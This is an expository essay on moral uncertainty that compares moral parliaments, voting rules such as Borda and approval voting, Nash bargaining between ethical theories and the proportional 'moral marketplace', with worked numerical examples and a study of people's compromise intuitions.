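The obvious deal is for Ruth to tell the truth and give the money to charity, which is worth 10 to each side. But under majority rule, the 60 delegates can win both votes and get 11, so they will refuse it.

Newberry and Ord's solution is proportional chances voting. Before the vote, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without a deal, the 60 delegates now have a 60% chance of winning each vote, so they expect 0.6 × 11 = 6.6. The utilitarians expect 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. Both sides prefer the deal, which gives each side 10 for certain. Even a small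 minority has something to trade, because each vote it gives another option raises that option's chance of winning.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost every delegate rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore keep a device from Bostrom's post, in which the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the person actually does whatever gets the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they never discover the deception. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly order the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

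A theory does not get more delegates because it implies that more is at stake. If Ruth has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which a lie is as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ deaths, that theory gets one delegate in a parliament of a million. That delegate can offer the others her vote on every other issue in exchange for theirs on lying, but her vote is worth very little to them.

The same feature causes trouble when there is only one decision to make. A participant in a 2014 online discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, described a choice in which option A is vastly worse than B on one theory and a tiny bit better on another, slightly more probable theory. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. My Favourite Option makes the same mistake. Excluding such cases doesn't seem right, since someone might face an important decision on her deathbed.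 Others suggested letting the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, or adding dummy bills to the agenda. Negotiating in advance would help, but the delegates would need to know how likely each kind of decision was. Normalising by variance over all possible choices raises the same difficulty.

The pretence about the lottery can also backfire. Suppose 12 delegates support option X, and the other 88 belong to eight parties of 11, each with its own favourite. All 88 think X is terrible and like the other seven parties' favourites almost as much as their own. If they believe the lottery is real, they see no point in uniting behind one option, because X would still have a 12% chance. So they vote for their favourites, and X wins with 12 votes. Approval voting, in which delegates can support several options, would probably prevent this, but it would change the rule the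 delegates are bargaining under.

Threats are another problem. Five delegates out of a hundred could announce that they will vote for something disastrous unless the others give them what they want. Under proportional chances voting, carrying out that threat would create a 5% chance of disaster. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't blackmail one another, but he admitted that he hadn't fully specified this. He also hadn't said who sets the agenda.

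### Compromises and coin tosses

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than averaging at finding compromises. Suppose a person takes two theories seriously and has three options.

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Maximising expected choice-worthiness can never select C, even though C may look like the most appropriate choice if a score of 0 means that an option is barely conscionable. Let w be the overall weight of T1, which reflects both the person's credence and the exchange rate between the theories, and let 1 − w be the weight of T2. The weighted averages are then w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.45 for C. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so A or B always beats C.

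If each theory has 50 delegates and they all vote for their favourites, each side has a 50% chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets 0. That lottery is worth 0.5 to each side and C is worth only 0.45, so delegates who care about expected choice-worthiness will all prefer the lottery. No other split of the delegates would make both sides prefer C. If T1 has 60, the other 40 would welcome C, because 0.45 is more than 0.4, but the 60 would be giving up 0.6 for 0.45. For both sides to gain from C, each would need fewer than 45 delegates out of 100, which is impossible.

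If a theory satisfies the consistency axioms, its scores already reflect its attitude to risk, so its delegates have no further reason to avoid a gamble, even when something so serious is at stake. If caution made C more attractive, C's score would already be higher. Only a theory that rejects the axioms could give its delegates a reason to prefer C.

The lottery never takes place, so the parliament can still produce the kind of result it was supposed to avoid. If T1 has 51 delegates, the person does A, which is barely acceptable according to T2.

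A parliament can agree on a better compromise. If C scored 0.55 on both theories, both sides would prefer it to the lottery as long as each had between 46 and 54 delegates. But if we score both theories from 0 to 1 and average them, weighting by credence, C also wins when the credence in each theory is between 45% and 55%. If C scored 0.9, it would win under both methods for any credences between 10% and 90%. So in these symmetrical cases, the parliament finds no compromise that averaging would miss.

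Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion about charity. Many donors, like Jane, want to divide their money between causes. Greaves models the parliament with John Nash's theory of bargaining, which recommends dividing the money in proportion to credence. However, on this model, that is no better than a lottery that gives one charity everything, with chances equal to the credences, and such a lottery wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to hedge. As Jane's case suggested, people also want to hedge against factual doubt, where there are no rival theories to bargain. Greaves finds this version of the parliament, if anything, slightly worse than maximising expected choice-worthiness.

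### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose someone has one-third credence in each of three theories and can leave her house to a hospice, a nature reserve or her brother.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice | Best | Worst | Second |
| Reserve | Second | Best | Worst |
| Brother | Worst | Second | Best |

If she can choose only between the hospice and the reserve, the delegates of T1 and T3 outvote those of T2, and the hospice wins. If the choice is between the reserve and her brother, T1 and T2 outvote T3, and the reserve wins. If it is between her brother and the hospice, T2 and T3 outvote T1, and her brother wins. So the parliament prefers the hospice to the reserve, the reserve to her brother, and her brother to the hospice, even though every theory has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

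Bargaining doesn't help, because each vote has only two options and the losing side has nothing to offer. Newberry and Ord call the cycle a major theoretical defect. They add that it would disappear if the parliament settled every choice in a person's life in one session, though that decision would be impossibly complex.

Given Beckstead's trilemma of recklessness, timidity and intransitivity, they think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting something like this. A parliament avoids recklessness by ignoring claims that more is at stake on one theory than on another. But this also means it can't take into account whether the choice between the hospice and the reserve matters far more on T2 than on the other two theories.

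### Other rules as voting systems

Newberry and Ord point out that the older rules for moral uncertainty also amount to parliaments, but with different procedures and no bargaining.

| Rule | Procedure |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides everything. |
| My Favourite Option | Approval voting: delegates vote for every option their theory permits, and the option with the most votes wins. |
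| Maximise expected choice-worthiness | Range voting: delegates score every option, and the option with the highest total wins. |

With range voting, the result depends on which scores the delegates are allowed to give. If they must report choice-worthiness on a common scale, we need the comparisons between theories that the parliament was supposed to avoid. If each delegate instead gives 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best, we are normalising each theory by its range.

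This makes the rules easier to compare. For example, a party with 12% of the seats shouldn't have absolute power over a country, which vividly shows what is wrong with My Favourite Theory. But if almost any rule counts as a parliament, telling a person to follow her moral parliament gives her very little guidance. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this worry, and also note that maximising expected choice-worthiness can draw on a widely accepted theory of decisions under uncertainty, whereas there is no accepted theory of the ideal parliament.

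### Theories that only rank options

Voting theory is most useful when moral theories only rank options, which leaves no amounts to average. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics is plausibly such a theory. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't determine which of these gaps is larger.

They imagine a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, and a riot will be much less likely. She has credence in three theories, which rank her options as follows:

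- 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism: convict, retrial, acquit
- 34% credence in a form of common-sense morality: retrial, acquit, convict
- 31% credence in a theory based on duties: acquit, retrial, convict

She should convict according to both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. Yet she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and 65% sure that convicting is the worst option.

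MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. With three options, each theory gives 2 points to the option it ranks first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last, and Julia weights the points by her credences. (With ties, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.) The retrial gets 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34, acquittal gets 0.96 and conviction 0.70, so she should order a retrial.

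Many voting theorists prefer methods that always choose an option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. These methods also recommend the retrial, which beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because greater credence in a theory can make them choose an option that the theory ranks lower. They imagine a military commander who has to get aid to a distant town and has credence in five theories. One popular method of this kind, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, recommends arming her soldiers heavily. New arguments then raise her credence in a theory that forbids killing civilians or engineers as a means to an end from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now recommends bombing an ammunition factory, which would kill ten engineers, although that theory ranks the bombing below arming her soldiers.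 The voting theorist Hervé Moulin proved that every method of this kind can produce such a result. The Borda rule can't, because extra credence in a theory always adds more points to the options it ranks higher.

But the Borda rule's result can depend on how many options there are. Suppose Ruth can either tell the patient the truth or lie gently. She has 60% credence in her own view, which favors the truth, and 40% in utilitarianism, which favors the lie, so the truth gets 0.6 points and the lie 0.4. Now add a clumsy lie, which both theories rank just below the gentle one. The truth gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, but the gentle lie gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Under the rule, Ruth should now tell the gentle lie, only because she has noticed a worse lie she could tell.

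MacAskill proposed to solve this with a measure over the possible options, so that two similar lies wouldn't count twice. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural measure can keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. He prefers the McKelvey uncovered set, which, roughly, rejects an option only if another option beats it head to head and does at least as well against all the rest. The truth beats both lies by 60% to 40%, so Ruth should tell the truth however many lies she can think of. In the case of the hospice, the reserve and the brother, the method leaves all three options open. I find this more honest than forcing a single answer out of three symmetrical rankings, though someone writing a will may still want one. Gustafsson adds that his argument about plans that every theory ranks lower also applies to the Borda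 rule.

### A parliament for dividing money between charities

In *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*, Shiller (2024) announced a program for working out such votes. The research organisation Rethink Priorities designed it to help donors who are unsure what matters. Users choose which worldviews get delegates and how many, select from 19 imaginary charitable projects, and pick a method for dividing the money.

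A worldview is a set of numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers represent how much it matters which creatures benefit, whether they are alive now or will exist later, whether a project creates good or prevents harm, what kind of value it promotes, and how risky it is. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse. The program calculates how strongly each worldview supports a project by comparing these numbers with a description of the project.

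Rethink Priorities used the program to model the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified as utilitarians, so the team gave utilitarian worldviews two-thirds of the delegates. The parliament could fund nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and preventing global catastrophes.

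| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing catastrophes |
| Maximise expected choice-worthiness | Shrimp welfare and a project on AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Projects in several areas |
| Moral marketplace | The widest spread of projects |

In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of the budget. Letting the worldviews bargain first, using Nash's theory, produces almost the same result.

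The community's moral views are the same in every row, so the large differences between rows come from the choice of method, though some of them reflect how the program implements each method. Under ranked choice voting, its delegates pick a single project, so that method could never divide the money. Under approval voting, delegates approve any division that gives them at least 80% of what they could get from their ideal division, which favours broad compromises. By default, each extra dollar also does less good than the last, though Rethink Priorities report that the general pattern remains without this assumption.

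Factual assumptions can matter as much as the method. The Cassandra Fund, a project that raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, does badly under every method Rethink Priorities shows for a parliament that represents all the worldviews equally. When the team made the project's benefits ten times larger, it became a favourite under expected choice-worthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. The team also found it hard to agree on the numbers for worldviews and projects, and they admit that theories about which acts are permissible may not fit this format at all. A later version for animal charities selects shrimp if it uses the Borda rule or ranked choice voting to pick one group of animals, but the team offers that result only as a proof of concept.

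The best method may depend on who is deciding. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* points out that voting produces one decision for everyone, while bargaining lets each worldview control some of the resources. A charity may have departments with their own budgets and different values, but it is stranger to imagine each of a single person's beliefs, including some she thinks are probably false, controlling part of her salary.

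### Parliaments without a moral truth

This is less strange if the delegates represent a person's values rather than her guesses about the truth. Suppose Ruth doubts that there is a moral truth. After thinking through every argument she knows, she still cares about both honesty and kindness, and doesn't feel that either overrides the other. More information might never settle the matter, since there may be no fact she has missed. She could still use a parliament to decide, with seats that reflect how much each outlook matters to her.

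Some objections to parliaments are weaker on this interpretation. Ruth doesn't wrong a theory by ignoring it, but if she cares about both honesty and kindness and considers only one when deciding, she neglects something she values. Even non-cognitivists who can't make sense of credences in moral claims can use the parliament to advise someone who feels torn.

Deciding how many seats each outlook should get is harder. If seats represent credences, Ruth can ask whether the arguments for a theory justify the number of seats she has given it. If they represent only how much she cares about each outlook, she could dislike the result of a vote, decide that she must care more about kindness than she thought, and vote again.

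## Bargaining between theories and dividing resources

Delegates in a moral parliament can often choose among several deals that they all prefer to no deal, and Newberry and Ord don't specify which one they would make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and adapt John Nash's 1950 solution for bargaining between people.

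### Multiplying the gains

Imagine one bargainer for each theory. The disagreement point is the outcome that we assume would follow if the bargainers reached no agreement. An option's gain on a theory is its score on that theory minus the disagreement point's score on the same theory. The person should choose the option with the highest value of

(gain on T1)^p₁ × (gain on T2)^p₂ × …

where p₁ is her credence in T1, and so on. She may also choose a lottery between options, but nothing that is worse than the disagreement point on any theory.

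Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. Let the disagreement point score 0 on both theories.

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

If she has equal credence in the theories, B's product is 0.7. A and C each have a product of 0, because one of the gains is 0, and a fair lottery between them has a product of 0.5. B has the highest product whenever her credence in T1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

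If her credence in T1 is 0.8, she should take a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. Its gains are 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8 on T1 and 2/3 × 0.7, or about 0.47, on T2. The product is 0.8^0.8 × 0.47^0.2, or about 0.72, slightly more than B's 0.7. Maximising expected choice-worthiness on the same scale would select A outright, because A averages 0.8, compared with 0.73 for the lottery and 0.7 for B.

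When the credence in T1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, expected choice-worthiness also selects B, so in this example the two rules differ only when one theory is much more likely than the other. In those cases expected choice-worthiness makes no concession to the less likely theory, but Nash's rule still does, giving B a one-third chance even at a credence of 0.9 in T1.

Nash's rule doesn't require a common unit. If her credence in T2 is 0.2, multiplying all of T2's scores by 100 raises every option's product by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5, so their order stays the same. The average, however, would now select C. Adding a constant to T2's scores also makes no difference to Nash's rule, because the disagreement point rises by the same amount and the gains don't change. So nobody can make a theory more influential by claiming that everything matters a trillion times as much according to it.

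How finely one divides theories doesn't matter either. If someone splits a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism into 0.3 and 0.5 for two identical versions, their gains of x together contribute x^0.3 × x^0.5 = x^0.8, the same as before.

Nash derived the version with equal exponents from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues set out:

- Changing the zero or unit of a bargainer's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
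- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

Critics of the last condition object that a person whose best possible result becomes unavailable may lower her expectations and settle for less, even if she was never going to get that result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this objection is about as strong for theories as for people.

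Their model also covers fewer theories than the parliament does. It requires every theory to satisfy the consistency axioms, and they don't know how to adapt it for theories that don't. If Ruth's view only ranks her options, or absolutely prohibits lying, a bargainer can't represent it.

### Where the bargaining starts

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree (the disagreement point). Ruth's theories aren't really negotiating, so there is no such fact about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible decisions. The table shows how three candidates would change the choice between A, B and C for someone with a credence of 0.8 in T1.

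| Disagreement point | Its score on T1 and T2 | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The worst score on each theory | 0 and 0 | One-third chance of A, otherwise B |
| Random dictator: a lottery decides which theory she follows, with chances equal to her credences | 0.8 and 0.2 | 64% chance of A, otherwise B |
| Doing nothing, if this scores 0 on T1 and 0.6 on T2 | 0 and 0.6 | B for certain |

A theory does better in the bargain when failing to agree would be less bad by its standards. If a random dictator decides when bargaining fails, T1 is favoured because it is likely to win the lottery. If nothing is done when bargaining fails, T2 is favoured because the status quo is already fairly good by its standards.

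Using the worst scores can make the decision depend on an option nobody would choose. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah gives out grants and is undecided between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All sentient creatures | Only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
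| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the theories, so that we can compare the products without the exponents. Without the rat experiment, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease has a product of 5 × 9 = 45, and the other two applications have 0. With the rat experiment included, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Cash now has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and eradicating the disease 65 × 9 = 585, so he should fund the cash transfers. Adding an option that is terrible for animals has therefore changed his choice to one that does less for them than eradicating the disease. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest disregarding such options when finding the worst scores, because others are at least as good on every theory and better on one. They note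 that the same fix can be applied to methods that normalise theories by their variance.

The random dictator avoids this problem, because no theory ranks the rat experiment first. But if there are only two options and the theories disagree about which is better, using the random dictator as the disagreement point leads to the same lottery as using the worst scores. With 60% credence in her own view, Ruth would have to use a lottery with a 60% chance of telling her patient the truth and a 40% chance of lying, whatever the stakes.

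Using "doing nothing" as the disagreement point can give one theory complete control, even an unlikely one, though it sounds like a more natural choice. If Ruth stays silent, her patient will realise that his son is dead. On the view that lying is wrong, silence is acceptable and any lie would be worse. Since the bargain can't be worse than disagreement by any theory's standards, Ruth must not lie, even if she has only 1% credence that lying is wrong. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the bargaining model is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, but not immune.

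### Caution about ethics but not about facts

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the gains, weighted by credence. Each further gain on a theory therefore counts for less than the last, so the rule favours options that do reasonably well on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that this is the wrong kind of caution, although it seems attractive.

Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories, and the disagreement point scores 0 on both. One act is certain to score 2 on T1 and 1 on T2. Another act depends on a coin toss. Heads gives the same scores as the first act, and tails gives 1 on T1 and 2 on T2. Expected choice-worthiness is 1.5 for both acts, so averaging treats them as equally good. Nash's rule favours the coin toss, because its expected score is 1.5 on each theory, which gives a product of 1.5 instead of about 1.41. The person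 accepts a gamble to make the two theories' expected scores equal. With larger numbers, she might accept a gamble between a wonderful outcome and a disaster for the same reason.

The rule can also favour a lottery between two options over either option alone, even when it treats the two as equally good. This violates independence. The nurse's preference for tossing a coin seemed to violate it too, but her patients had a claim to a fair draw, and theories have no such claim.

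In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choice-worthiness, which normalises theories by the spread of their scores. They thought the best objection to this conclusion would appeal to fanaticism. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining and describes the comparison as an open question. This is still less than supporters of the parliament had hoped for, since normalised averages have many of the same attractions.

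### One decision or all of them

The draft's other main objection concerns how many decisions the bargain covers. Jenny has to make two choices that don't affect each other. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which score the combinations as follows.

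| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

For a utilitarian, the killing matters little and the donation matters a great deal, while the reverse is true for common-sense morality. If Jenny considers both choices together and measures gains from the worst score on each theory, −10, then letting two die and preventing extinction gains 19 on both theories. Every other combination gains 0 or 1 on at least one theory. The bargainers therefore trade, and each theory determines the choice that matters more to it.

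If she considers the choices separately, no trade is possible. The rule requires her to toss one coin to decide whether to kill someone and another to decide where to send the money. Under both theories, the two tosses have an expected score of 0, compared with 9 for the trade.

Maximising expected choice-worthiness on a fixed scale gives the same answer however one groups the choices. If the numbers in the table are comparable, letting two die is 1 unit worse according to utilitarianism and 19 units better according to common sense, whatever Jenny does with the money. But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that averaging normalised scores can also depend on the grouping.

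Ideally, Jenny would settle her whole life in a single bargain, but nobody can do this, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both choices together, so she should make the trade. She can't decide now what to do in every future situation, so her bargain doesn't have to cover her whole life. This gives a sensible answer in Jenny's case, but it makes the right decision depend partly on how far ahead someone can plan, so two people with the same credences and opportunities might have to act differently because one finds it easier to think about several decisions at once.

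A bargain can also cover too much. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, considers trades across different ways the universe might have been. "Astronomical waste" is the loss of the vast number of future lives that the universe's resources could support. Suppose someone has equal credence in egoism and total utilitarianism, and doesn't know whether the universe could support some large number of lives or a thousand times as many. A thousand times as much is at stake for a utilitarian in the larger universe, while the stakes for an egoist are the same in both.

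Without a deal, the egoist and the utilitarian each control half of the person's resources, whichever universe she lives in. They could instead agree that the egoist will control everything in the small universe and a tenth in the large one. If both universes are equally likely, the egoist's expected share rises from 50% to 55%. If all the person's resources are worth 1 to the utilitarian in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one, the utilitarian's expected value rises from about 250 to 450. Both should therefore accept. But if the person then discovers that she lives in the small universe, the deal requires her to ignore utilitarianism completely, although she still finds it as likely as egoism.

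Nobody made this deal, and a utilitarian could refuse to act as if someone had. Dai later acknowledged in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. Restricting the bargain to plans a person can decide on now would also exclude the deal, because once she knows the size of her universe, she can't decide what to do in another one. But this restriction has a drawback that Gustafsson found in other rules. Before she knew which universe was real, both theories ranked the plan with the trade above the one she will follow.

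### Dividing money in proportion

A much simpler compromise is to divide one's money among the theories in proportion to one's credence in each, and spend each share as that theory recommends, as in Jane's 60–40 split between deworming and soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues connect this idea with the "worldview diversification" of Open Philanthropy, a funder with billions of dollars to give away.

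Splitting works for Jane because her two gifts don't interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine in which partial efforts to save two groups of animals do interfere. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. You have enough bricks to block one shaft completely, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If you block neither, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If you divide the bricks between the shafts, the water washes debris into both and kills every animal.

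You might have equal credence in Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much.

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Using half the bricks as each view recommends leads to the worst result on both views, while blocking neither shaft is nearly best on both. Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8 for blocking neither, but the survivors add up to 18 and 9. Their argument works with either pair.

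Treating bricks like money is rather literal, as Kaczmarek and colleagues admit, but a donor can make the same mistake with real money. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can give to a fertility programme, a contraception programme or a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the scores are

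Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If she gives half to fertility and half to contraception, the gifts cancel out and both scores are 0, as if she had thrown the money away. If she gives everything to bed nets, both scores are 3.

Telling each theory's representative what the other prefers wouldn't help. Suppose the anti-natalist spends her half on contraception. The utilitarian gets 0 if he spends his half on fertility and −3.5 if he spends it on bed nets. If she buys bed nets instead, he gets 6.5 from fertility and 3 from bed nets. He does better with fertility whatever she does, and she likewise does better with contraception. They face the same prisoner's dilemma that Edgar and the other farmer faced over their pasture, so they need an agreement that both will keep.

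### Representatives who own their shares

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from proportional splitting and let the theories' representatives bargain. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is what would happen if all the representatives spent their shares as they liked. They make a contract only if each of them prefers it to the disagreement point, and Nash's rule selects which contract they make. The gains in Nash's rule don't need exponents to reflect the credences, because the credences already determine the shares.

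In Jane's case, the disagreement point scores 0 on both theories, so she should maximise

(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The answer is to spend everything on bed nets. If she had 90% credence in total utilitarianism, its representative would get a score of 8 without a contract, so it would refuse to spend everything on bed nets, which would give it only 3. But without a contract, the representatives would still waste money by cancelling out each other's gifts. Under Nash's rule they would agree to spend about 78% on fertility, 22% on bed nets and nothing on contraception, which both prefer to the original 90–10 split.

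When Jane is choosing between deworming and soup kitchens, the representatives have nothing to trade, so the 60–40 split stands. The theory also leaves people more freedom than averaging often does. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car. He is fairly confident of common-sense morality, which lets him either buy the car or donate the money, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. The common-sense representative doesn't mind whether her share goes to the car or to charity. So George may give away everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view.

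Two of the co-authors had developed related theories. In Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), the bargainers also receive resources in proportion to credence. Harry Lloyd's property rights theory, described in the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, starts with a person, J, who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities concerned with the future. The theories agree about everything else in her life. Neither is risk-loving, so on each theory a certain donation of $x to a charity it favours is at least as good as a lottery with an expected donation of $x. A 60–40 split is therefore at least as good on both theories as a lottery that gives everything to one charity with 60–40 odds, and it is better on a theory that is averse to risk. This gives J a reason to divide her money that doesn't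 depend on treating theories fairly, but the argument only compares dividing with a lottery, not with giving everything to one charity outright.

Ownership also makes the disagreement point less arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose the point by checking which decisions it leads to, whereas Kaczmarek and colleagues take it from the analogy with a market, in which people who can't agree keep what they own. But the analogy can make the rule insensitive to the stakes.

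Suppose Jane has equal credence in two theories. On the first, a dollar for deworming does 100 times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens. On the second, soup kitchens do 1% more good than deworming. In the moral marketplace, she has to divide her money equally, because the second theory's representative would lose slightly by giving her share to deworming and has no other decision on which to ask for something in return. If the bargaining started from giving no money, Nash's rule would send everything to deworming. That would be nearly twice as good as splitting on the first theory and less than 1% worse on the second, and neither comparison needs a common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the split in Jane's original case is attractive partly because the decision is important on both theories. When the decision hardly matters on one theory, proportional splitting loses much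 of its appeal.

### Choices that can't be divided

Money is easy to divide, but a choice such as whether Ruth tells the truth can't be divided. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory. The winner decides, but before the draw the representatives can agree on what they will do if they win.

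In the flooded mine, the lottery has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open scores 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to do that whoever wins. By the same reasoning, the doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients should split it between the woman and the chimpanzee. Splitting scores 49 to the lottery's 25 if the chimpanzee doesn't count, and 98 to 75 if he counts fully.

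Sometimes the theories' representatives cannot reach an agreement. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers, and you can stop it only by pushing a man with a heavy backpack in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives want opposite things, so there is a 10% chance that you have to push him. Of the three co-authors, one finds this result plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

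They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives still bargain as if the lottery will take place, but the person chooses the option most likely to win it. In this case, you would leave the man alone. Newberry and Ord's parliament uses much the same device, and Kaczmarek and colleagues defend it by arguing that a theory of what to do under moral uncertainty should recommend a definite act.

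However, like My Favourite Option, this version can ignore the stakes. With two options and nothing to trade, it requires someone with 51% credence in one theory to follow that theory, even if the other counts this as a grave wrong. The first version gives the other theory a 49% chance of determining the choice, which is safer but still leaves a 51% chance of doing what that theory counts as a grave wrong.

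### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements about compromise fit the product or the sum. American adults, recruited online, imagined that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the case, the proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives or cut the cost of a medical visit.

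In one case, a proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saves all three groups $51 each. The first proposal has the larger sum ($203 compared with $153), but the second has the larger product (51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651 compared with 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201).

The main set of cases used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101. Maximizing the product and maximizing the sum led to different proposals in 162 of 19,657 possible cases, and the researchers sampled 18 of these. They presented each in four contexts to three participants, which gave 216 responses for each way of displaying the numbers. One display was a bar chart in which the largest total area marked the largest sum, and another was a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the largest product. Each condition had 102 participants.

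| Display | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Guessing would produce about 33% for each. The charts can't have created the preference by making the product easier to see, because that preference was strongest with the chart designed to show the sum. But people found the task difficult without a chart. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people chose it in only 56 of 132 responses (42%) when they saw the numbers alone, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

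To check whether participants simply liked equal outcomes, Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product wherever the two disagreed, however large the penalty. They also preferred the product to maximising the smallest benefit.

These results support the product as an account of how people think a public body should treat different groups. They support it less as a rule for Ruth, because a theory, unlike a group that gets $1 while others get $101, can't complain of unfair treatment. The groups' benefits were also in the same units, so the participants never faced the difficulty that makes Nash's rule attractive for ethical theories. Moore and colleagues suggest adapting their method to conflicts within one person, such as someone who wants a burger but worries about animals. That could show whether people still prefer the product when nobody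 can be treated unfairly.

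## How to search for a defensible ethical view

To use a rule for moral uncertainty, a person must first decide how likely each ethical theory is. Averaging, parliaments and bargaining all start from Ruth's 60% credence in her own view and 40% in Anna's, and reversing those figures could reverse the advice. Even the best rule would not correct credences she had formed carelessly. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be too confident, but otherwise set aside the question of which credences to have. They also leave open whether their rules apply to the credences a person actually has or to the ones she ought to have.

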